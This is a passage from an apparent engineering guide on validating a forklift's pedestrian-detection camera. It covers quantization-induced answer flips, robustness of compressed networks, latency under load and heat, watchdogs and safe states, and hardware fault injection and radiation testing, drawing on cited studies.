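| Merged boxes | overlap of the two boxes | at least 90% |
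| Command | time of the first command to slow down | at most one frame later |

If the outputs differ, the team can find the cause by replacing one stage at a time. For example, it can feed the workstation's prepared image into the truck's network. If the difference disappears, the fault lies in the image preparation, perhaps because the software swapped red and blue or resized the image differently. The team can also compile an FP32 build for the truck's chip to separate the effects of the compiler from those of quantization.

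Next, the team repeats the tests on its robustness slices on the truck. Replayed recordings work well for counting missed encounters, because the network does not affect the truck's movement until it triggers the first command. After that, the real truck would slow down and its camera would capture different images, so the team needs driving trials to test the rest of the encounter.

Replaying 10,000 frames at normal speed takes 17 minutes, so the company could do it on all 200 trucks while they charge. But stored frames bypass the lens and the sensor, so to find faults in those, the team has to put several trucks in front of the same staged scenes. If 10% of the trucks in a large batch have a badly focused lens, a sample of five has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 29 has a 95% chance.

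### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose the workstation build and the truck build each classify 98% of 10,000 frames correctly. The totals look identical, but a frame-by-frame comparison gives this result:

| | Truck build correct | Truck build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Workstation build correct** | 9,680 | 120 |
| **Workstation build wrong** | 120 | 80 |

The answer changed from correct to wrong in 120 frames and from wrong to correct in another 120, so accuracy is the same even though the outcome changed in 2.4% of frames. Of the truck build's 200 errors, 120 are new.

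Language-model researchers call such changes flips. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed a model's accuracy by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could flip. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give a formula that connects the two figures:

new accuracy = old accuracy + V × (2f − 1) / N

Here V is the number of flips, f is the share of flips that are improvements, and N is the number of test cases. In the forklift example, V is 240 and f is one half, so accuracy stays the same. It would also stay the same with 400 flips if half were improvements.

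McNemar's test shows whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It is a paired test, meaning that it compares two builds on the same frames. It ignores the 9,760 frames with unchanged outcomes. If the builds are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

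and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is (120 − 120)² / 240 = 0, so the test gives no evidence of a net loss. This doesn't prove that the builds are equally accurate, because a true loss of up to about 0.3 percentage points would still be compatible with the data.

Pairing the results by frame makes the test much more sensitive. If 20 answers had become worse and only 4 better, accuracy would have fallen from 98% to 97.84%. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 0.15% of the time. The same difference would not be statistically significant in a test that treated the two results as coming from separate sets of frames.

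But the test only compares the number of losses with the number of gains, and a loss and a gain may not be equally important. Suppose that 117 of the 120 new errors come from nine encounters, each lasting 13 frames. The truck now misses nine people whom the workstation build would have detected. The 120 corrected frames may help nobody, if the workstation build had already detected the person in another frame of the same encounter. The team should draw up the same table for encounters, in every slice. Encounters also suit the test better than frames, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent.

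The team can derive a limit on new misses from the miss-rate requirement. Every miss by the truck build is either one the workstation build also made or a new one, so the truck build's miss rate can't exceed the workstation build's miss rate plus the rate of new misses. If the workstation build misses 0.4 in 1,000 encounters, the team could allow 0.6 new misses in 1,000 and stay within its limit of 1 in 1,000. Both rates are estimated from samples, so both need confidence limits.

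This comparison takes little work because people only have to check the encounters on which the builds disagree, since only those can contain a new miss. The team can use it to reject a bad build before spending 100 hours on staging encounters, but the final build still needs the staged test.

### Whether compression weakens robustness

Studies disagree about whether compressed networks cope worse with noise, blur and bad weather. In CrowdCC, INT8 slightly reduced the effect of corruption about as often as it increased it. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*. They compressed three image classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, in 15 ways and tested them on small photographs with the same 15 corruptions as in ImageNet-C. They calculated the mean corruption error (mCE)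 relative to each uncompressed network instead of AlexNet, so a score below 100 means fewer errors than before compression. In 69% of cases, the compressed network scored 100 or lower.

These are the averages for the three networks with some of the methods. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so the network can adapt to it.

| Method | mCE, CIFAR-10 | mCE, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
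|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100 | 100 | 85.2% | 69.1% |
| INT8 after training | 105.5 | 109.0 | 84.2% | 64.4% |
| Pruning | 88.0 | 98.0 | 88.2% | 70.1% |
| Quantization-aware training | 88.1 | 94.6 | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Quantization-aware training, then INT8 | 141.8 | 117.2 | 73.5% | 58.5% |

Pruning and quantization-aware training both include further training, which the uncompressed networks did not receive. Accuracy on clean images also rose, so much of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the compression. INT8 conversion without extra training made the networks worse on both datasets.

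The last two rows show why the team should test the converted file. After quantization-aware training, the networks looked better than the originals, but converting them to INT8 reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 15 percentage points. Networks that were also pruned kept their accuracy after the same conversion, so the loss isn't inevitable.

*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 values. The accuracy of DeiT-small, an image-classification transformer, fell by 0.9 percentage points on clean ImageNet photographs, from 79.9% to 78.9%. It fell by 5.6 points with strongly altered contrast, from 39.5% to 33.8%, and by about 4 points with three types of noise. With 3-bit weights, the model still classified 73.6% of clean photographs correctly, but its average accuracy across these four corruptions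 was only 12%, compared with 34% at FP32.

The paper concentrates on the worst cases at the highest severity, so these losses are not typical. It also reports hardly any loss for ResNet-50, but that network's file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes. Most of its weights were probably still at full precision, so the result is weak evidence about quantized networks of that kind.

As a remedy, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues add a small trained correction to the network's output and leave the quantized weights unchanged. For DeiT-small, the correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under altered contrast, but at most 0.4 points under noise. For ResNet-50, it added 7.4 points under one type of noise, although quantization had removed only 0.15. Extra training can evidently improve robustness by much more than quantization reduced it, so it may also explain the good results of Da Silva and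 colleagues.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One used mostly 8-bit numbers, often with retraining, and averaged over all corruptions. The other used 4-bit weights and selected the largest losses. Both found that quantizing networks without further training increased errors on corrupted pictures.

### Robots and inference engines

Image classifiers handle each picture separately, whereas a robot's action changes what its camera sees next. In this closed loop, small errors can build up, or the robot can correct them. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran more than 180,000 simulated episodes and used McNemar's test to compare each quantized model with its original on the same tasks.

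On the standard tasks, nearly all the 4-bit and 8-bit versions succeeded about as often as the originals. Differences appeared when the researchers changed the camera angle, lighting, wording or other conditions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for some of the 4-bit versions.

| Model and method | Standard tasks | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
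| π0.5, ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, plain rounding | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

ActQuant and QuantVLA, which were designed specifically for robot models, did worse than plain rounding. They also reduce the precision of the values that pass between layers, but Bukhari and colleagues could not establish whether this alone caused the losses. For GR00T N1.5 with QuantVLA, the gap grew with the size of the change, and at the hardest level the success rate fell from 56.2% to 43.8%.

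Plain 4-bit rounding was harmless for most of these robot models, but 4-bit weights clearly hurt DeiT-small. Size may be part of the reason, since the robot models have billions of weights and DeiT-small has about 20 million. The measures also differ, because a robot can succeed despite some imprecise movements, while a classifier gets only one attempt at each picture.

The inference engine, the program that runs the network, also affected the results. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same unquantized π0.5 file on two engines. Success on the standard tasks was similar, at 96.5% and 97.0%, but under changed conditions it was 86.6% on one engine and 82.9% on the other. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the loss from 4-bit plain rounding on any of the four models. The model starts each movement from random noise, and one engine reused the same noise, so the robot could repeat a failed movement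 when the model was uncertain. This may account for about half of the gap, and differences in image and text preparation may explain the rest, but the evidence for both explanations is tentative. A tester who compared a quantized model on one engine with the original on the other would have mistaken the engine's effect for an effect of quantization.

The choice of chip mattered less. On a smaller set of identical episodes, two data-centre processors and a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, produced the same outcome 90–99% of the time, and their overall success rates were similar.

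Comparing outputs on stored pictures did not predict these results. Two 4-bit versions of π0.5 had similar average errors in their movements, 3.3% and 3.6%, but under changed conditions one lost 2.3 points and the other almost nothing. The version with the 3.6% error also crashed on one of its three engine settings, because one picture produced a number too large for the 16-bit format. The crash ended 68 episodes, and the average error did not predict it. The forklift team therefore needs driving trials with the final build as well as its stage-by-stage comparison.

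### Language models on phones

Two files labelled "4-bit" can contain quite different models. Li and colleagues converted the same weights into three 4-bit formats for two common phone engines, llama.cpp and MNN. They tested how well each version sorted user requests into 151 categories, with 1 as the best score. Scores from repeated runs differed by about 0.015.

| Model | llama.cpp | MNN, default | MNN, more careful rounding |
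|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, trained for the task | 0.767 | 0.659 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not trained for the task | 0.538 | 0.351 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.918 |

MNN's default format rounds weights in blocks of 64. The llama.cpp format uses blocks of 32, searches for a suitable scale for each block and keeps the most sensitive layers at 6 bits. MNN was the fastest engine for 4-bit models on three of the four phones, so a developer who compares only speed could easily choose the least accurate version.

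Li and colleagues tried 364 combinations of model, precision, engine and processor on the four phones, and 76 failed to run. The size of the weights predicted only 35 of these failures. The others included crashes, missing functions in graphics drivers and models that ran out of working memory even though their weights fitted. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full specifications but no measurements, it picked combinations that broke the limits on speed, memory or energy in 60% of the hard cases.

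However, their own speed and accuracy figures for 4-bit models on llama.cpp come from different builds. They measured speed in one format and accuracy in another because the graphics software could not run the more accurate format.

Testing every compressed version of a model on real tasks takes a lot of resources, so developers often measure how closely each version's next-word probabilities match the original's. Nikolić and colleagues tested this shortcut on 28 versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, those closer to the original tended to score better on tasks (the correlations between distance and score were −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, which developers are most likely to consider, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. Distance from the original still predicted how many answers changed, but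 it did not reliably predict whether they got better or worse.

These models have 24 and 35 billion weights, too many for most phones. The researchers are also affiliated with ByteShape, which itself publishes quantized models. Still, their formula explains why the shortcut fails. The shortcut measures only the number of flips, but accuracy also depends on their direction. A developer can use the shortcut to discard badly damaged versions, but has to choose among the rest by testing them on tasks with known answers, in the format and on the engine that users will get.

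## Testing deadlines and availability under load

A forklift's camera can find every person but still fail by reporting them too late, as happened when the log program delayed the box around a pedestrian. Accuracy tests can't reveal such delays, because the box gets the same score whether it took 10 ms or a second. The team therefore has to test separately whether results arrive on time and whether the camera is running.

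### Measures of lateness

| Measure | Definition | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average latency | mean response time | estimates of load and energy use | whether any result meets the deadline |
| P99 | response time that 99% of results stay within | a claim that at most 1% of results are late | how late the slowest 1% are, and whether they cluster |
| Share of late results | late or missing results divided by all expected results | a direct check of a requirement such as "99.9% on time" | whether the late results cluster |
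| Longest run of late results | most late results in a row | how long the truck drove without a current result during the test | how long a run could get in untested conditions |
| Worst-case execution time | upper bound on the time a program needs on a given processor, for any permitted input | together with a bound on waiting time, a guarantee that no result is late | delays from other programs, if nobody has analysed them |

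Tools can calculate a worst-case execution time for simple programs on simple processors. This is much harder on a chip whose processors share memory, so teams often report the longest time they have measured. A later run could take longer, so that time is not an upper bound.

At 10 frames a second, the camera handles 36,000 frames an hour. A build with a P99 of exactly 100 ms meets a 100 ms P99 limit, but up to 360 frames an hour can still be late.

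The harm depends on how the late frames are spread. In the earlier example, the camera gets 13 frames of a person before the truck is too close. Suppose the software discards late results. If the 360 late frames are scattered, an encounter rarely loses more than one or two of its 13. If they form one 36-second block, about 1% of encounters fall entirely within it and are missed, ten times the camera's limit of 1 miss in 1,000. Even the stricter requirement in the team's specification, 99.9% of frames on time, allows a block of 36 late frames every hour, which would cause about 0.67 misses in 1,000 encounters, two thirds of the limit. The team therefore adds a requirement of at most two late frames in a row.

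Keeping late results can be worse than discarding them. If frames arrive every 100 ms and the processor needs 110 ms for each, working through every frame in order puts it another 10 ms behind each time. After 100 frames it is a second behind, and the truck has travelled 3 metres since the camera took the picture. The software should skip to the newest frame instead.

*Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (Roy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of late results and the longest run of them for a simulated robot at 45 °C. When the robot used its largest detector on every frame, 60% of results were late and the longest run lasted 12.5 seconds. When it switched to a smaller detector after slow results, 44% were late but the longest run lasted only 0.9 seconds, so reporting the share alone would have missed most of the improvement.

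### How to run the test

The forklift team could test timing in five steps:

1. Measure from the camera's exposure to the arrival of the command at the drive unit. The network accounts for only 45 of the 100 ms.
2. Install the release build with all the truck's other programs. Load the processor, memory, storage and radio separately to find the causes of delays, then all together. Base the load levels on recordings from working trucks and add a margin.
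3. Put the device, in its sealed housing, in a chamber at 40 °C. Wait until its temperature stops rising before starting the eight-hour run.
4. Time the results with a clock outside the device.
5. Count missing results as late, and report every run separately.

To time the system with an external clock, the team could show a picture of a person on a screen in front of the camera. A recorder would log the signals from a light sensor on the screen, the camera's exposure output and the cable to the drive unit. The exposure signal is needed because the camera doesn't capture a person who appears just after one exposure until the next, almost 100 ms later. The full delay can then approach 200 ms even though the system meets its 100 ms requirement.

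An eight-hour run contains 288,000 frames, but a backup program that starts once per shift could delay hundreds of them at once. Confidence in the result therefore depends more on how many runs and trucks are tested than on how many frames.

### Stable answers, late results

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) tested the effect of load on one board, a Jetson Orin Nano Super. Swami ran the image classifier MobileNetV2 on the same 500 pictures in two ways, on the GPU with TensorRT at FP16 and on the CPU with ONNX Runtime at FP32. The time limit was 100 ms per picture, as on the forklift. Swami ran ten trials of 500 results at each level of load.

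To check whether load changed the answers, Swami compared each picture's probabilities for all 1,000 classes with that picture's averages on an idle board. A result counted as unstable if any probability differed by more than 0.05. This test can reveal changes that don't affect accuracy, because a probability can drift without changing the top answer. No difference exceeded 0.025 in any of the 107,500 results, so none was unstable. The 0.05 threshold is Swami's own proposal, and medical use would require clinical validation.

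The answers stayed the same, but the CPU path became much slower.

| Load | Average latency, CPU path | P99, CPU path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU at 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU at 50% | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| CPU at 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU at 100% | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The combined load consisted of 75% CPU load, half-full memory, four Bluetooth connections and disk writes. Under this load, the graphics processor's latency still averaged 10.6 ms, with a P99 of 10.9 ms.

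With the CPU at 25% load, average latency was a third of the deadline, yet more than 1% of results were late. Under the combined load, the CPU path's 75th-percentile latency was over 100 ms, so at least a quarter of its results were late. On the forklift, that would mean at least 9,000 late frames an hour. Swami writes that 1% of results exceeded the limit by 65%, but that 1% is the share of results that took longer than 165 ms, not the share that missed the 100 ms deadline.

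The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the paths comes from the graphics processor's isolation, because the paths also differ in runtime and precision. The graphics timings also include preparing the picture and converting the output to probabilities, while the CPU timings cover only the network. These differences don't affect the finding that the CPU path became seven times slower under load.

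*Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, using a model that answers questions about pictures. The CPU and graphics paths on the Jetson used identical weights and the same server software. Saturating the CPU cut the model's speed by 41.5% on the CPU path and by 8.3% on the graphics path. The graphics path was therefore much better isolated from CPU load, but not completely. The study measured only average speed, so the slowest results may have slowed more.

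Separating the workloads can also protect the other programs. Liao and colleagues ran a model on a Raspberry Pi 5 alongside a program that loaded the CPU. That program kept 52% of its normal speed when the model also ran on the CPU, and 95% when the model ran on a separate accelerator.

Damaged pictures affect timing much less than a busy processor does. In *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026) ran three YOLO object detectors on a Jetson Nano, using batches of 129 pictures artificially degraded with blur, fog, darkness or camera failures. On average, P99 changed by about 1 ms or less from a baseline of around 30 ms. Such a small change is plausible because these networks do nearly the same arithmetic for every picture.

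For one detector, however, P99 occasionally rose by up to 25 ms under severe faults, more than the forklift's reserve of 10 ms. In a batch of 129 images, the slowest one or two determine P99, so these peaks may reflect only a few slow results. The study did not load the processor with other programs, so its fault-injection results don't show whether the detectors would meet their deadlines on a busy device.

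### A clock outside the device

Software usually measures its own speed by reading the device's clock before and after computing each result. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) checked this method on a Jetson Orin Nano. The test program switched an output pin on before each run of the network and off afterwards. A logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals, sampled the pin 10 million times a second. In 35 runs, on an idle board or under memory load, the software's timings agreed with the analyser's.

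They then made the board write continuously to storage during three runs of 100 results each. All three software logs looked complete and normal, with a P99 of about 2.3 ms. But one of the external recordings contained only the synchronisation signal from the start of the run, another contained about 60 of the 100 results, and the third was empty.

Swami and Chougule could not determine the cause. The pin may have switched incorrectly, or the computer recording the signals may have lost data. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. The experiment shows that a complete software log is not enough to confirm the timing, though it doesn't prove that any result was late. The forklift team should count the commands on the drive unit's cable and compare the total with the log. If the two differ, the team should investigate the run and keep it in the report.

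Averages over several runs can hide problems too. With the network on the CPU, memory load lowered the average P99 from 220 to 209 ms. But in one of the five runs, nearly every result took about 198 ms, while the other runs varied widely.

The same model also took 171 ms on average on the idle CPU, compared with 14.5 ms in Swami's earlier experiment on a similar board. The later paper doesn't explain the difference. The forklift team can't safely rely on a published latency figure, even for the same network on similar hardware.

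### Heat

A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to avoid damage, a response called thermal throttling. Liao and colleagues ran their model for 30 minutes at a time in a room at about 20 °C. On the Raspberry Pi's CPU, throttling began after 14 to 17 minutes, too late for a ten-minute test to detect, and by the end the model was about 24% slower. With the accelerator, the same board stayed about 30 °C cooler and lost no speed. The Jetson stayed at or below 65 °C on both paths.

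If the forklift's network lost 24% of its speed, its running time would grow from 45 to 59 ms. The total would rise from 90 to 104 ms, and every frame would be late.

A simple model explains why the air temperature matters. Once the chip's temperature has stabilised,

chip temperature = air temperature + thermal resistance × power

Roy and colleagues assumed a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt, a power of 25 watts and throttling at 90 °C. The chip therefore settles 50 °C above the air temperature, which leaves a margin of 20 °C in a laboratory at 20 °C and none at 40 °C, the upper limit of the forklift's operating domain. Their measurements on a laptop fitted the heating model well, but the laptop never throttled.

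Measured slowdowns vary with the device and workload. Ahmadi found that air temperature changed power consumption on a Jetson TX2 by about 20% on average, but running time by at most 5%. Roy and colleagues cite a test in which a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C throttled under an artificial stress program but not with an object detector that used about half the power. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro running a language model slowed to 41.5% below its peak speed. The forklift team therefore has to test its own workload in its own housing.

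Heat also weakens the isolation between processors. *ThermE* (2026) reports that activity in one part of a Jetson AGX Orin warms the others, so a busy CPU can slow a neural network on the GPU without competing for GPU time. The built-in protection reacted only after the board had used up most of its thermal margin, and then lowered the clock speed in steps. Latency can therefore stay steady for a long time and then jump.

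A longer deadline makes throttling much less harmful. In the simulation by Roy and colleagues, the deadline equalled the largest detector's median time, so about half of that detector's results were late even on a cool chip. When the deadline was 25% longer, the robot that switched detectors was late on only 0.5% of frames at 45 °C, although the chip throttled 12% of the time. For the forklift, a smaller network or a lower driving speed could provide similar slack.

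### Availability and restarts

Engineers measure availability as a share of operating time:

availability = time working / (time working + time down)

If each camera restarts once every 100 hours and each restart takes 30 seconds, its availability is 99.992%. The fleet would still have about 4,000 restarts a year, totaling 33 hours of downtime. At five encounters an hour, the trucks would meet about 167 people during that downtime.

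These encounters use up about 8% of the 2,000 misses that the camera's limit allows each year, which the team can accept if it counts them in the total. The estimate assumes that restarts are unrelated to the number of people nearby. If crowded scenes overload the software and make it crash, more people will be at risk than estimated.

The availability percentage doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. A 0.3-second freeze every hour gives the same percentage as a 30-second restart every 100 hours. The system misses three frames during the freeze, while a truck at full speed travels 90 metres during the restart.

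The team also has to define what counts as working. *Dependability in Edge Computing* (2017) distinguishes hard failures, in which a resource is unavailable, from soft failures, in which it still works but less well. A throttled camera that takes 104 ms to deliver each result may run all day, but it misses the deadline every time. The forklift's availability should count only the time when results meet the deadline.

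For the same reason, a restart lasts from the last on-time result before the failure to the first on-time result after it. The operating system may report that it is ready much earlier. *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (Luo, Sun and Wang, 2026) describes a service robot built around a retired Jetson board. The graphics software alone took 21 to 23 seconds to start before the robot's first speech-recognition result. A forklift with a similar delay would have less than 10 seconds left for the rest of a 30-second restart.

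*FailLite* (2025) lists human error, power cuts, empty batteries, broken hardware, wrong settings and attacks as causes of crashes, and describes crashes as more likely at the edge than in the cloud. Corrupted memory can also crash a program. The team should trigger several kinds of crash and time each recovery.

To support a limit of one restart per 100 hours at 95% confidence, the team needs about 300 hours without a restart. Ten trucks could collect those hours in 30 hours each, but runs that short would not reveal a program that slowly fills the memory and crashes after 80 hours. Some trucks therefore have to run as long as they would in normal use.

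### Watchdogs and the safe state

A watchdog is a timer that restarts a device unless the software keeps resetting the timer, so it can end a freeze that would otherwise last until somebody notices. The software should reset the watchdog only after a new frame has passed through every stage. If a separate program resets it on a fixed schedule, the network could hang for hours without triggering a restart. The check also needs frame numbers, because a faulty camera might keep sending the same picture.

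A watchdog doesn't protect anyone during the restart, so the specification has to name a safe state, which the truck enters without help from the failed device. In this example, the camera sends the drive unit a message after every frame, even if the aisle is clear. If three messages in a row fail to arrive on time, the drive unit slows the truck to walking pace and sounds an alarm. By then, a truck at full speed has travelled about 0.9 metres since the last message. Stopping abruptly would be riskier than slowing down, because the load could fall.

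If the timeout made the truck slow down after a single late message, a camera that just meets its requirement of 99.9% on time would cause up to 36 slow-downs an hour, and the team allows only one unnecessary slow-down. Waiting for three late messages in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if delays were independent. Delays often cluster, so the team has to check this timeout against the longest runs of late messages measured under load. Pasandideh and colleagues cite experiments on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Nano in which tight fixed timeouts caused false alarms in up to 30% of cases, mainly because of competition for memory.

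The robot built by Luo and colleagues shows why a device that receives commands needs its own limits. The robot's main computer tells a microcontroller to send the motor a fixed number of pulses, and the motor stops after the last one. A normal command ends within 1.08 seconds, even if the main computer crashes. But the microcontroller has no watchdog or command timeout and doesn't check the number of pulses. According to calculations from the robot's code, a corrupted message requesting the largest possible number of pulses could keep the robot moving for 47 minutes.

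The forklift team can test its safe state by cutting the camera's power, stopping its software, freezing its picture and delaying its messages, first on a parked truck and then on a closed track. Each time, an external recorder should show that the drive unit slowed the truck within the time limit. The truck must also stay at walking pace until the camera is delivering results on time again, because a device that is still starting up may send a few messages and then stop.

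## Testing resistance to hardware faults

Hardware faults can make a camera stop working or send wrong results on time. A watchdog can restart the camera in the first case but does nothing about the second. The forklift team needs to estimate how many faults its trucks will have, then cause some deliberately and record what happens.

### From a flipped bit to a missed person

A transient fault is a brief disturbance that leaves the hardware intact, such as a particle strike or a voltage dip. A permanent fault is physical damage, such as a memory cell that always reads 1 (a "stuck-at" fault).

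If a transient fault flips a bit in an intermediate result, the processor overwrites that result when it handles the next frame. But a flipped weight stays wrong until it is reloaded. Reloading doesn't help with a stuck memory cell, which corrupts the new copy too.

Suppose the flip hits a weight of 0.42, which the INT8 build stores as 42. Flipping the lowest bit gives 43, or 0.43, which hardly matters. Flipping the second-highest bit gives 106, or 1.06, and flipping the highest bit, which determines the sign, gives −86, or −0.86. Even these larger changes may be harmless, for example if the network multiplies the weight by zero in the current picture, or if a person's score drops but stays above the threshold. If the score falls below the threshold, the result is silent data corruption. A flip can also crash the program, typically when it hits an instruction or a memory address.

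*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) reports all these outcomes on a USB accelerator. The researchers held a small coil above the chip and fired one electromagnetic pulse per trial. In 256 trials with the image classifier ResNet-50, 122 pulses had no noticeable effect, 7 changed the accuracy slightly and 48 made the device hang. In the other 79 trials, accuracy fell from 78% to between 2% and 3% without the software reporting an error, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model.

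Pulses fired at the idle device after the model had loaded caused a similar collapse in 68 of 256 trials. A check that runs only when the model loads would miss these faults. The researchers chose the coil's position and voltage to produce faults, so these figures don't measure how often faults occur in normal use.

### A failure budget

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion device-hours. In this invented example, the forklift's network has 2 million INT8 weights, which take up 16 megabits, and each megabit has upsets (flipped bits) at a rate of 1,000 FIT.

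16 × 1,000 FIT = 16,000 FIT

16,000 / 1,000,000,000 × 400,000 fleet hours = 6.4 upsets a year

If 1% of these upsets cause a dangerous wrong output, the dangerous rate is 160 FIT. The fleet would have 0.064 such events a year, or about one every 16 years. Performance level d allows fewer than 1,000 FIT for the whole safety function, so upsets in the weights would account for 16% of that limit. The remaining 84% has to cover the other memory, the processor and every other component from the lens to the brake.

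The harm also depends on how long the corruption lasts. Assume that a dangerous corruption makes the camera miss everyone. If each truck reloads its weights at the start of every eight-hour shift, the corruption lasts four hours on average and affects 20 encounters, which adds 1.3 missed encounters a year across the fleet. If the trucks ran all year without reloading, the corruption would last 1,000 operating hours on average and add 320 missed encounters a year, 16% of the 2,000 that the camera's limit allows.

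| Input | Invented value | Source of the real value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 16 megabits | the build |
| Upset rate | 1,000 FIT per megabit | a beam test of the same type of memory, scaled to radiation at the site |
| Share of dangerous upsets | 1% | fault injection into the build |
| Operating time | 400,000 hours a year | truck logs |
| Time between reloads | 8 hours | software settings, checked against logs |

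The upset rate and the dangerous share are the hardest to obtain. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) show how to measure the upset rate. They put a chip running a small neural network in a neutron beam and counted 492 flipped bits in a memory of 262,144 bits, after 1.18 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre. Dividing the number of flips by the neutrons per square centimetre gives the memory's cross section, the effective area a neutron has to hit to flip a bit. It was 4.17 × 10^-9 cm², or about 1.6 × 10^-14 cm² per bit.

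A common reference value for sea level is 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour. At that rate, the memory would have about 200 FIT per megabit, a fifth of the figure in the forklift's budget. The memory would take about a million years at sea level to receive as many neutrons as it did in just over seven hours in the beam.

Another type of memory could easily have a rate several times higher or lower, and location affects the rate even more. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites upset rates that correspond to about 40,000 FIT per megabit in an airliner at 12 km and about 42 million in low Earth orbit.

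### Software, simulation and beams

To find what share of upsets are dangerous, the team has to cause faults and observe the results. The main methods trade off realism, visibility and cost.

| Method | Realism | Visibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software injection: a program flips bits in weights or intermediate results | limited to what software can reach | the tester knows exactly which bit changed | low, on ordinary computers |
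| Register-level simulation: the tester flips bits inside a simulated chip | includes the chip's internal registers, but the tester still chooses the faults | the tester can follow a fault through every register | high, because it runs slowly and needs the chip's design |
| Radiation beam: particles hit the real device | highest, because they can hit any circuit in the beam | mostly limited to outputs and logs | very high, because it needs a special facility |

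Running time can differ greatly between fault injection methods, even when they run on ordinary graphics processors. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), injecting stuck-at faults into registers and arithmetic units at the level of individual instructions took about 96 hours, while injecting faults into the weights took about 3 hours. The two methods ran on different processors, so the comparison is only rough.

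Tests that inject faults in software usually flip one bit at a time. This is a suitable model of a particle hitting a memory cell, but a poor model of faults in arithmetic circuits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on more than 3 million simulator hours of injecting faults into the logic gates of a graphics processor. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns in the corrupted results. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number.

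Simulating the chip also reveals weak points that a program can't reach. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds up the products in 32-bit registers called accumulators. One product is at most 16,384, but flipping a high bit in an accumulator can change the sum by more than a billion. These were the worst results for a single flip in an accumulator:

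- It changed the answer in about 25% of cases in a simple network that reads handwritten digits.
- It changed the answer in about 2.5% of cases in LeNet, a network with more redundancy, on the same digits.
- It changed the answer in about 30% of cases in a version of LeNet for CIFAR-10 photographs, which was only 71% accurate without faults.

Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the answer. Accumulators are vulnerable because they hold large numbers and hold them for longer. But a chip has far fewer accumulator bits than weight bits, so particles hit accumulators less often. The team has to multiply the fraction of each part's faults that are dangerous by that part's upset rate, then add up the results.

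### What beam tests reveal

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of silent data corruption. They put a small Linux computer with an accelerator in a proton beam while it classified photographs in batches of 100. In one batch, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird.

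The usual health checks found nothing wrong. The program was running, results arrived every 23 to 24 ms as usual, the system log contained no related message and the power readings were normal. The board had passed a memory test just before the batch, but the test covered only 0.5% of the memory. A watchdog relying on these signals would not have intervened. The wrong answers ended only when the researchers reloaded the accelerator, as they did after every batch. The next batch failed to finish, so it is unclear whether the reload had removed the problem.

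The computer also stopped working seven times. Two of these failures needed only a restart of the program, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended after the researchers turned off the beam and cycled the power.

Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong answers as one event, because a single corrupted state probably caused them all. Counting them separately would make the failure rate look 39 times as high. The forklift team should record both the number of events and how long each lasts, since its failure budget depends on both.

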